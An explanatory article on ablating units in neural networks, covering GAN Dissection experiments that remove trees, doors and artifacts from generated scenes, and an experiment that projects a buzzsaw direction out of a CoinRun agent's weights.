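# Removing learned concepts from image generators and game-playing agents by ablating neurons

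## What units, concepts and ablation are

In neural network research, ablation means disabling chosen parts of a trained network and observing what changes. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) switched off a small set of units in a network that generates pictures of churches, and the trees in the pictures shrank or vanished while the buildings stayed. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues edited a game-playing network to remove the effect of one internal signal, and the agent began running into buzzsaws it had almost always dodged before. These results might show that each network kept a concept in one small place and that the researchers found it. Whether a selective loss is enough evidence for that depends on what counts as a unit, a concept and a loss.

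### Layers, channels and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the products and passes the results on. Many layers also apply a rule to each result, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Most networks that handle images are convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. Each number in the grid is an activation. In the church generator, layer 4 has 512 channels, each an 8 by 8 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations per picture.

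A unit, as Bau and colleagues use the word, is one channel, and "neuron" usually means the same thing in this literature. Switching off a unit therefore switches off one filter's output across the whole image, unless the researchers confine the change to a region. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines units more broadly to include weighted combinations of neurons, which are usually called directions.

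A concept is a category that people can name (tree, window, buzzsaw) and that some test can detect in the network's output or behaviour. Bau and colleagues used a separate image-labelling network to decide which pixels show a tree. Hilton and colleagues had no output image to label, so they counted the levels that the agent lost by hitting a buzzsaw.

### Three kinds of network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks during training. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and its output is used to improve the generator. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design used in the tree experiment, and describes discarding the discriminator after training. *Understanding the Role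 of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a version in which 512 random numbers pass through 15 convolutional layers, starting on a 4 by 4 grid and ending with a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The generator produces a new church for each new set of random numbers, and it learns to do this without being told what a tree is.

Cutting this pipeline at some layer divides it into the layers before the cut, *h*, and the layers after it, *f*. A latent code *z* produces the activations *r* = *h*(*z*) at the cut, and the picture is *f*(*r*). The later layers build the picture from *r* alone, so *r* must contain the information about every tree in the picture. For Bau and colleagues, the open question is how *r* encodes that information. A tree unit in a generator activates before there is any tree to detect, so it is not a detector in the ordinary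 sense.

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In training, the developers add varying amounts of random noise to pictures, sometimes until nothing else is left, and the network learns to predict the noise that they added. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process from pixels to a smaller compressed grid, and the widely used model Stable Diffusion has this design. It denoises the grid, then decodes the result into pixels (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023).

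The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At each position of the half-finished picture, the network compares the local activations with every word's vector and converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to add in a mix of the words' information. This happens at every step, and Rombach and colleagues give 25 to 1,000 steps as the typical range. A GAN generator runs only once per picture, whereas a unit disabled in a diffusion model stays disabled through every step unless the researchers switch it back on partway.

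A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Hilton and colleagues' agent plays CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which it must dodge hazards and reach a coin. Its network processes one 64-by-64-pixel frame through five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. Nine of the last layer's ten outputs give the policy, a probability for each possible action, from which the program draws the next move. The tenth is the value estimate, a prediction of future reward. The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the value estimate amounts to the chance of finishing the level, with a discount for delay. The network has no memory and receives only the current frame, so a buzzsaw can affect the next move only through that frame's activations.

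### Ways of switching a unit off

For example, a layer might have three units, with activations (6, 2, 3) at one position. The first unit is associated with trees, and a unit in the next layer adds the three activations, each with a weight of 1.

| Method | What the researcher changes | Activations | Next unit's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | nothing | (6, 2, 3) | 11 |
| Zeroing | unit 1 becomes 0 | (0, 2, 3) | 5 |
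| Mean ablation | unit 1 takes its average over many images, say 2 | (2, 2, 3) | 7 |
| Resample ablation | unit 1 takes its value from another image, say 1 | (1, 2, 3) | 6 |
| Projecting out (1, 1, 0) | the component along that direction goes | (2, −2, 3) | 3 |
| Deleting a weight | the weight from unit 1 becomes 0 | (6, 2, 3) | 5 |

Projecting out a direction *v* means replacing the activations *a* with *a* − (*a*·*v*/‖*v*‖²)*v*. For example, if *a* is (6, 2, 3) and *v* is (1, 1, 0), then *a*·*v* is 8 and ‖*v*‖² is 2, so subtracting 4*v* from *a* leaves (2, −2, 3). If *v* is instead (1, 0, 0), the result is (0, 2, 3), which is the same as setting the first activation to zero.

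Deleting the weight in the example has the same effect on the sum as zeroing the unit, because only one unit receives its output. A real unit feeds many others, so one has to delete all of its outgoing weights to get the same result. Hilton and colleagues built their projection into the weights of the following layer. Their directions lay close to single channels, so projecting out a direction was nearly the same as zeroing a channel or deleting all of its outgoing weights.

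Zero is the most obvious replacement value, but it is arbitrary. If unit 1 never falls below 2 on any normal image, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training, rather than one that signals "no tree". In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of the information that the unit carried, from spoofing, the harm done by the replacement value. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the later layers in a state they were never trained for. To reduce it, they search for the constant that hurts performance least. On a name-completion task in the language model GPT-2 small, the damage under that constant was, for the median component, only 11.1% of the damage under zeroing. The percentage need not be the same in an image generator, but there too, some of what disappears after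 zeroing may disappear because of spoofing.

Mean and resample ablation keep the activations nearer to their usual range, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they remove what varies between inputs and keep what is constant. A unit that signals sky in nearly every church picture would still signal a lot of sky after mean ablation.

### Units that respond to several things

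The table treats unit 1 as the tree unit, but real units are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A unit that responds to both pines and palms may just be a tree unit, because pines and palms are related. In the CoinRun agent, Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature that also responds to a white square in the top left corner of the frame, where the game displays the agent's speed. Removing that feature would reduce the agent's ability to detect coins and possibly its ability to detect its own speed.

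*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard view, which treats features as directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Functions such as the ReLU act on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Sometimes the features are merely rotated relative to the units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotation alone is enough to make units polysemantic. If a layer with two units represents trees along (1, 1) and domes along (1, −1), both units respond to both concepts. Zeroing the first unit turns the tree signal into (0, 1) and the dome signal into (0, −1), which weakens both signals without removing either. Projecting out (1, 1) removes the tree signal entirely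 and leaves the dome signal unchanged. The tree concept has its own direction in this layer, but a researcher who only switches off single units will miss it.

Superposition is harder to deal with. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. According to Elhage and colleagues, this is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once and they seldom interfere. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which two neurons store three colours, with red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2). Zeroing the first neuron removes red and shrinks green and blue by about 13%, leaving them easy to tell apart. This would look like a successful, fairly selective removal of red. Zeroing the second neuron leaves red untouched but moves green and blue to the same point,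 (−½, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. Projection does not solve the problem, because each colour overlaps with the other two and removing any one shortens the others.

### Influence, selectivity and completeness

Researchers who report that ablating some units removed a concept may be claiming up to three separate things.

Units influence a concept if ablating them changes how the network handles that concept. This influence has to be measured on the concept itself, because a unit that matters greatly for one category out of hundreds may hardly affect the network's overall accuracy.

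An ablation is selective if it changes little besides its target. In a 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed 20 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They chose the units for their importance to the class "ski resort". Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is impressive, but an average over 365 classes can hide large losses in a few of them. The overall drop would be the same if accuracy had fallen to zero on nearly five average classes and stayed the same on the rest.

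Showing that an ablation is selective also requires a comparison, because removing any units may do harm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), a study of language models, compared each ablation with removing a random set of the same size and make-up, and with removing the parts that mattered for other tasks. For whole attention heads and processing blocks, removing the parts important for a task usually hurt performance on that task more than removing the random set. But removing another task's parts often hurt about as much, because largely the same blocks served every task. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their task.

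Completeness means that after the ablation the network has no other way to produce or detect the concept. An ablation can easily have influence without being complete. For example, a lamp has two switches, either of which can light it. The owner uses switch A on 27 evenings of the month and switch B on the other three. An electrician disconnects A. The lamp now stays dark on 27 evenings, so A had influence, and the radio still plays, so the change was selective. But the lamp still lights on the other three evenings, and it would light on all thirty if the owner used B every time. An electrician who checked only on the 27 evenings would wrongly conclude that the lamp could no longer be lit.

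The same wiring can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a useful switch look useless. If the owner leaves both switches on every night, disconnecting A changes nothing, even though A could light the lamp alone. This spare capacity is called redundancy, and image generators have plenty of it. Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) report in *Network Bending* that changing single features of StyleGAN2, a later GAN, does not normally produce any meaningful result, and they attribute this to redundancy. In a generator of kitchen scenes, Bau and colleagues found a unit associated with large windows, but they also found many pictures with large windows in which that unit never activated.

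Localisation is the claim that a concept is represented in an identified small part of the network. Its strong form requires influence, selectivity and completeness together. The 2018 paper by Bau and colleagues comes close to stating the strong form as a goal, since they look for a set of units on which the drawing of an object mainly depends, such that it is insensitive to all the other units in the layer. Switching off the chosen set tests whether the drawing depends on those units. Fewer trees in the resulting pictures cannot establish that the drawing of trees is insensitive to the other units, because the researchers left those on.

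## Experiments that removed objects from GAN scenes

To find the units that cause an object to appear, Bau and colleagues first searched for units whose activity coincides with the object in the generated image. They then forced sets of units on and off to see whether the object appeared and disappeared. Their generators were Progressive GANs that Karras and colleagues had trained on LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene.

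### Matching units to objects

The search starts with a generated picture and a segmentation network, which labels the pixels of an image. Bau and colleagues used one trained on labelled scene photographs, with labels for 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Running it on a picture of a church gives a map of the pixels that show trees.

Each unit has a map too, but a much coarser one, so the researchers enlarge it to the size of the picture and keep the pixels where its value exceeds a threshold. If A is the set of pixels kept for unit *u*, and S is the set of pixels labelled as concept *c*, the agreement between them is the intersection over union (IoU):

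IoU(*u*, *c*) = E|A ∩ S| / E|A ∪ S|

Here E is the average over random latent codes. For example, if the unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels, the trees cover 12,000 and the two overlap on 6,000, then the IoU is 6,000/16,000, or 0.375, where 1 would be a perfect match.

For each pair of unit and concept, Bau and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises *I*/*H*. *I* is the mutual information between whether the unit is above the threshold at a pixel and whether that pixel shows the concept, such as a tree, and *H* is their joint entropy. The ratio is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. They set the thresholds using a separate sample of pictures.

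Even the units that matched an object well did so only approximately. One unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. A living-room unit matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. In total, 31 of the 512 units in that dining-room layer matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 units in the living-room layer matched sofas.

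Whether single units match objects depends on the layer. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first convolutional layer matched an object. Many did in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onwards the units matched materials, edges and colours. Every layer carries information about a sofa, but single units match it only in some layers, so a claim that certain units hold a concept applies only to the layer they are in.

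### Measuring what a set of units causes

A unit can overlap with trees without causing them. To test for a cause, Bau and colleagues divided the layer's activations into those of a chosen set of units U, at chosen positions, and all the rest. They then replaced the activations of U with zeros (ablation) or with constants **k** (insertion):

*x*_off = *f*(0, rest)
*x*_on = *f*(**k**, rest)

For each unit, **k** holds its average activation at positions where the concept is present. The average causal effect compares the two pictures:

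δ(U → *c*) = (E[*s_c*(*x*_on)] − E[*s_c*(*x*_off)]) / E[*s_c*(*x*)]

The term *s_c* is 1 at a pixel labelled *c* and 0 elsewhere, and the averages run over latent codes and positions. Dividing by the amount of *c* in unedited pictures puts rare and common objects on the same scale.

This score mixes the power to remove an object with the power to add one. Suppose that trees normally cover 20% of pixels. With set one ablated they cover 4%, and with set one forced on they cover 30%, so the score is (30 − 4)/20 = 1.3. With set two ablated they cover 18%, and with set two forced on they cover 44%, so the score is (44 − 18)/20, which is also 1.3. But ablating set one removes 80% of the tree pixels, while ablating set two removes only 10%. Set two can produce trees, but the generator seldom depends on it to do so.

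Trying every set is impossible, since there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Instead, Bau and colleagues gave every unit a dial α between 0 and 1 and adjusted all 512 dials together:

*x*_off(α) = *f*((1 − α) ⊙ *r*, rest)
*x*_on(α) = *f*(α ⊙ **k** + (1 − α) ⊙ *r*, rest)
α* = argmin(−δ(α) + λ‖α‖₂)

In these formulas, *r* is the activations of all units at the chosen positions, "rest" is the activations at the other positions, and ⊙ is unit-by-unit multiplication. A dial at 1 fully ablates or inserts its unit, and a dial at 0 leaves it unchanged. The term with λ penalises large dials, which favours a small set of units. Each dial starts at the unit's IoU for the concept, divided by the highest IoU of any unit. The search then adjusts the dials by gradient descent over random pictures and positions, and the researchers keep the 20 units with the largest dials.

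Half of the positions used in the search already show the object. The other half don't, but would if every unit were set to **k**. Ablation can remove the object only from the first half, and insertion can add it only to the second, so the search credits units for both effects. Some of the 20 units may have been selected because they add trees, as set two would be. However, when Bau and colleagues scored removals from conference rooms, they reported only the share of the object's pixels that ablation removed, so set two could not have scored well there.

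### What vanished and what only shrank

Bau and colleagues ablated increasingly large sets of tree units in the church generator, using the same units for every picture. As they ablated more units, fewer trees remained, but the buildings stayed. They report that ranking units by α rather than by IoU had a stronger effect on trees as the set grew.

Removing units chosen only for their overlap with a concept can still have a large effect. In their 2020 paper on individual units, Bau and colleagues ranked the layer 4 units by IoU for trees, removed the top 20 and measured the result over 10,000 random pictures. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, which is good evidence that these units, only 4% of the layer, influence how trees are generated. But the ablation was incomplete. Smaller and fewer trees remained, covering nearly half the original area, and the information for them must have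 come from the other 492 units.

In the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues also tested a generator of conference rooms. They found 20 units for each of five kinds of object and ablated each set while generating 1,000 random pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

How easily an object could be removed also depended on the generator. Across generators of five types of scene, windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or became fewer, and in others similar-looking objects, such as paintings, replaced them.

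Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when the generator has learned that it is less optional in a scene. Chairs define a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the training photographs would include few conference rooms without chairs or bedrooms without windows. The researchers did not test this hypothesis. One test would be to train two bedroom generators on sets of photographs that differ mainly in how many bedrooms have windows, then compare how easily the windows can be removed.

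A simpler explanation that fits the same results is that the ablations left too many matching units active. Bau and colleagues allowed 20 units for every object, but some objects have many more. If a generator has 65 sofa units, switching off 20 leaves 45. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, an extended abstract of the same work, write that not every object has "a simple causal encoding", which is compatible with either explanation. The two explanations predict different results for larger ablations. If spare units are the problem, ablating 100 chair units should leave a plausible conference room without chairs. If the generator has never learned to draw such a room, the chairs should persist or the image should become incoherent. Until someone runs that experiment, the persistence of chairs is weak evidence about how the generator stores them.

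### What appears in the gap

Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that when they removed trees from generated church pictures by ablating the tree units, the edited pictures showed the parts of the building that the trees had covered, including walls and windows. They infer that the generator computes more of the scene than it finally shows, and that the ablation reveals this hidden detail.

This inference is plausible, but the same picture could arise in at least two ways. Layer 4 might already represent the window behind the tree. Or it might represent only a building with a tree in front, and later layers might fill in a likely stretch of wall once the tree signal is gone. Checking whether the window units are active behind the tree before the ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

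Removing an object can also change distant parts of the picture. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a kitchen generator in which adding windows to a wall also adds reflections to shiny tabletops, and removing the windows removes the reflections. Under a strict measure of selectivity, the lost reflections would count as damage, but a person would probably consider the change correct, since a table should not reflect a window that isn't there. Counting changed pixels outside the object is therefore an unreliable way to judge how selective a removal was.

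### Forcing door units on

Inserting an object, unlike removing one, shows whether a few units are enough to produce it. Bau and colleagues took 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator and set them to their typical door values at a single position of the 8 by 8 grid, which covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the picture. On buildings, this produced doors whose size, orientation, material and style suited the wall around them. It worked particularly well where there was already a window or brickwork. It produced no doors in the sky or on trees. Some of the new door pixels came from enlarging an existing door.

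In a 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures, forcing 20 units chosen by IoU to a high value. Again, doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

To find out what happened to the doors that failed to appear, Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers. They divided the change in each channel by that channel's usual magnitude, so that channels with large values would not dominate. The change was small at layer 4, grew through the network and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14 it was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. They conclude that later layers can suppress a door that doesn't suit its surroundings, but they don't explain how.

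These failures are evidence against the strong form of localisation, in which drawing a door would not depend on the rest of the layer. The 20 units had the same values on a wall and in the sky, and only the other activations differed, yet a door appeared on the wall and not in the sky. Drawing a door therefore depends strongly on activations outside the set. The 20 units may still carry a signal for "door here" that the later layers use only in a suitable context, which would be a weaker kind of localisation than the formula in the 2018 paper describes.

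### Removing visual faults

GANs also produce artifacts, unnatural patches such as smears and distorted textures. Bau and colleagues asked whether particular units caused these too. For each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a generator, they looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 that activated it most, and flagged the unit if those pictures had visible faults. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes.

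They then ablated the 20 units and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. As a control, they also ablated 20 random units. Neither paper's main text reports such a control for the tree experiment. The figures below are from Bau and colleagues.

| Units ablated | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
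| 20 random units | 43.17 |
| 20 units flagged by people | 27.14 |
| 20 units flagged automatically | 27.6 |
| Both flagged sets together (30 units) | 26.1 |

Consistent with the FID results, human judges preferred the pictures with the flagged units ablated to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were ablated. Bau and colleagues measured the FID on 10,000 pictures that strongly activated the flagged units. These pictures had the most to gain from the ablation, so a random sample would presumably improve less. The extended abstract by Bau and colleagues gives different FID values for the same comparison, with a fall from 52.87 to 32.11 and a random control at 52.27, but the proportional drop is similar.

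In the random control, removing 20 arbitrary units left the FID practically unchanged, so the layer seems to tolerate small losses well. The buildings might have survived the loss of almost any 20 units, so their survival is weak evidence that the tree units were specific to trees. That evidence must come mainly from the drop in trees. Removing random units would probably not halve the number of tree pixels, but this would have to be measured to be sure.

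In the automatic method, the researchers scored each unit by generating 200,000 pictures and computing the FID of the 10,000 that activated it most. Only ten of the 20 worst units on this measure were among the 20 that people had flagged. Yet ablating either set improved the pictures by nearly the same amount, and ablating all 30 units improved them only slightly more. The ten shared units may have caused most of the faults, or many units may contribute to the same faults, so that ablating any of several different sets of 20 would help about as much. Ablating the ten shared units alone would distinguish these possibilities.

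*Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that each kind of artifact involves multiple units in a layer, and that simple ablation cannot correct every kind. Ablating 15 units related to a texture fault corrected it well, but ablating more units to cover more faults also destroyed normal content and raised the FID steeply. *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) links artifacts to rarely active units, which can be found and ablated without anyone labelling pictures first.

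### Zeroing units compared with rewriting weights

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* compares ablating units with editing a layer along a direction that involves many units. A StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes added text resembling stock-photo watermarks to the middle or bottom of its pictures. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten generated pictures and found the 60 units most strongly associated with it. They tried zeroing the top 30 units, zeroing all 60, and making a small change to one layer's weights, then counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures.

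| Edit | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| Zeroing 30 units | 0 | 6 |
| Zeroing 60 units | 0 | 4 |
| Changing the weights | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 30 units removed the watermarks in the middle of the picture but not those at the bottom. Zeroing another 30 removed only two more watermarks and began to distort the rest of the scene. Changing the weights instead removed all the visible text and altered little else.

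The weight change is closely related to ablation. If *k* is the list of activations that a layer receives at one position, and *W*₀ stands for the layer's weights, the edit replaces *W*₀ with

*W*₁ = *W*₀ + Λ*d*ᵀ

so the result changes by Λ times (*d*·*k*). An input with no component along *d* gives exactly the same result as before. This is called a rank-one change because it depends on a single direction. Zeroing unit *i* is one example, in which *d* is 1 at unit *i* and 0 elsewhere, and Λ cancels that unit's contribution. Projecting out any other direction is another example. Zeroing 30 units amounts to 30 changes of this sort, each restricted to a single unit.

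Bau and colleagues set *d* = *C*⁻¹*k*\*, which need not be a single unit. Here *k*\* describes the activations at the watermark, and the matrix *C* records how strongly the units are active, singly and in pairs, over ordinary pictures. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ reduces the influence of whatever the watermark has in common with ordinary content. An optimiser then chose Λ to reproduce a picture from which the 30-unit ablation had successfully removed a watermark. The resulting weight change generalised better than the ablation it copied.

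One would expect this if the watermark had its own direction in the layer but no units of its own, like the tree signal along (1, 1) in the two-unit example of the previous section. However, the optimiser was free to choose what Λ added, so the edit may have covered the watermark signal with something else instead of deleting it. The ablation could only use zeros, and some of the distortion at 60 units may be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. The watermark may also still appear in rare cases, since a count of zero in 1,000 pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

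Other edits in the same study affected only part of a concept. Bau and colleagues used a change with ten directions to remove trees that stood in front of buildings, and the generator could still draw trees beside buildings. A unit-by-unit search for "tree" would not distinguish the two. Another edit, to a face generator, removed most glasses but left the side pieces of some pairs and kept the distortion that the missing lenses would have caused.

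### The segmentation network as guide and judge

In the 2018 design, the segmentation network helps choose the units and then scores the result. The search for α selects units whose ablation makes the tree label disappear, so it could favour units that change leaves into a texture the network fails to label, even if a person would still see a tree. This probably doesn't explain most of the effect, since the trees visibly disappear in the published examples. The 53.3% figure in the 2020 paper is also less exposed to this problem, because Bau and colleagues chose those 20 units by overlap in unedited pictures, not by how ablation changed the label. But the same network still supplied both the original labels and the final count.

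The segmentation network is imperfect, and Bau and colleagues report that it achieves a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects. Averaging over thousands of pictures can smooth out random mistakes, but not mistakes that an ablation makes more common. An ablation could do this by degrading the pictures, because the network learned from photographs and performs worse on pictures that do not look like them. When Bau and colleagues applied the network to an older, lower-quality bedroom generator, they found units for "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels disappeared when they ignored units associated with unrealistic pictures. If an ablation causes similar errors, the score might count a garbled chair as a missing one.

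The segmentation network has no label for some concepts. One living-room unit, for example, consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture. To see how common this was, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe what activated each of the 512 units in one layer. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and human raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. Its labels are therefore usually right, but it missed 47 units, almost a quarter of those that people could name. An ablation could remove one of these unlabeled concepts without the score showing the loss.

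In one of the five cases where the label was rejected, people who saw the 20 pictures that most activated the unit called it a sofa unit. The automatic method labelled it "ceiling" because, across 1,000 pictures, it mostly responded to ceilings. A researcher who ablated this unit to remove sofas and then checked only the sofas would miss any effect on ceilings.

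## The experiment that blinded a CoinRun agent to one hazard

Researchers can measure the effect of ablating part of a game-playing agent by what happens in the game. CoinRun records which object killed the agent, so the measurement doesn't depend on a segmentation network that might mislabel a damaged picture. Hilton and colleagues used these records to test whether an agent detected buzzsaws using a signal they had found inside its trained network.

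### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right while avoiding stationary hazards, such as buzzsaws, and moving ones, such as enemies that walk left and right. The level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies by touching a hazard, or reaches 1,000 time steps. A good agent needs between 50 and 500 time steps to finish a level.

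The game builds each level from a random seed, which determines the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, so an agent that gets a new level every time cannot succeed by memorising levels and has to recognise hazards wherever they are. However, only the layout varies this way, and the game uses a small set of images for its objects.

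Each frame is centred on the agent. Two small squares in the top left corner show its horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey, because a network without memory could not work out the speed from a single frame.

Hilton and colleagues trained their network for about 2 billion time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate predicted. The network has five convolutional layers, named 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a. The first has 16 channels and the others have 32 each. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

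The experiment focuses on layer 2b, the third of the five layers. The network has no residual connections, which would let information skip layers, so everything the policy receives about a buzzsaw must pass through layer 2b's 32 channels. This makes the layer a good place for an ablation.

### Finding a direction for buzzsaws

To find out which activations in layer 2b mattered, Hilton and colleagues measured how much each one contributed to the value estimate. If *A*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations on frame *x*, and *F* for the rest of the network up to the value estimate, then the estimate is *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)). The researchers used a method called integrated gradients:

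attribution(*x*) = *A*(*x*) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A*(*x*)) dα

The method scales all the activations together from zero to their actual values, measuring along the way how steeply the value estimate responds to each one. It then multiplies each activation's average slope by that activation's final value. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten steps.

The averaging matters when a response levels off. Suppose the value estimate rises by 0.1 for each unit of a coin activation up to 2, then stays flat. If the activation is 4, the slope at that point is zero, so a method that used only this slope would attribute nothing to the coin. The average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.05, and 0.05 × 4 is 0.2, the amount the coin added. The attributions for a frame sum to *V*(*x*) − *F*(0), the actual estimate minus the one the network would give if every activation in the layer were zero. A positive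 attribution means that an activation raised the estimate, as a coin usually does, and a negative one means that the activation lowered it.

This produces a number for every channel at every position in every frame, which is too much to read. Hilton and colleagues collected the attributions from a few thousand frames into a table, with one column per channel and one row per position in each frame. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates every row as a sum of a few recurring patterns, without using negative numbers. Since attributions can be negative, they put the positive and negative parts into separate rows. Each pattern is a list of 32 numbers, one per channel, so it is a direction in the layer's activation space.

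NMF also works on the activations themselves, but it then finds the most common patterns rather than those that most affect the network's output. The first four directions from activations responded mainly to walls, the ends of platforms and the speed display. With attributions, one of the four directions responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or enemies moving right.

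The researchers labeled each direction by hand, after finding the frames and positions where its response was strongest and looking at the image patches around them.

At this stage, the evidence that the network used these directions to detect hazards was fairly weak. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it, although a buzzsaw should only lower the value estimate. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations between features cause this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The estimate would be the same either way, but the wall's attribution would change sign.

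The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the value estimate, but the agent picks its moves from the policy. A direction could have a large effect on one and little on the other. Editing the network and letting the agent play tests the policy directly.

### Projecting the direction out of the weights

To blind the agent to a feature, Hilton and colleagues projected out its direction *v*. They wrote the projection as a matrix:

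*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖²

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. Suppose a layer has three channels with activations (2, 5, 1) at some position, and the second channel responds to buzzsaws. If *v* is (0, 1, 0), the projection zeroes that channel and gives (2, 0, 1).

Now suppose that *v* is (0.1, 1, 0). The product *a*·*v* is 5.2 and ‖*v*‖² is 1.01, so the projection subtracts about 5.15 times *v* and leaves roughly (1.49, −0.15, 1). Although *v* leans only slightly towards the first channel, that channel loses about a quarter of its activation because the buzzsaw channel was so active. If the first channel detects platforms, the projection would weaken the platform signal whenever the buzzsaw signal is strong. The second channel has become negative, which the ReLU would prevent in the unedited network.

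The real directions were close to single channels, so the edit was nearly the same as ablating one unit out of 32, and these side effects should have been small. Zero is also a less arbitrary replacement value here than in many networks. A ReLU channel that detects buzzsaws would presumably be at or near zero whenever no buzzsaw is in view, so the later layers would have received that value throughout training. Spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense, is therefore less of a worry than for a unit that is always active.

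Hilton and colleagues built the projection into the weights of the next convolutional layer, 3a. Its filters cover 5 by 5 positions, and at each of those 25 positions a 32 by 32 weight matrix *W* connects the incoming channels to the outgoing ones. The researchers replaced every *W* with *PW*. Because *P* is symmetric, (*PW*)ᵀ*a* = *W*ᵀ(*Pa*), so the edited layer gives the same output as the original layer would with *v* projected out of its input. The edit applies at every position of every frame, and the researchers did not retrain the network, which might have let it recover.

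Because the directions lay so close to single channels, the experiment cannot show whether the agent relied on the channel or on the direction. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) proposes that researchers show that removing a combination of units does more damage than ablating single units before they conclude that a network relies more on combinations. For the CoinRun agent, this would mean zeroing only the largest channel in the buzzsaw direction and comparing the number of collisions with the number after removing the whole direction. If the two numbers were the same, the small components of *v* would be irrelevant and one could fairly call the channel a buzzsaw unit.

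### What the edited agents ran into

Hilton and colleagues made two separate edits, one for buzzsaws and one for enemies moving left. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit. They also ran the original network on levels where the buzzsaws were invisible but still deadly. The figures are percentages of levels, and the totals are sums of the other columns.

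| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 13.05 |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 6.09 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 32.35 |

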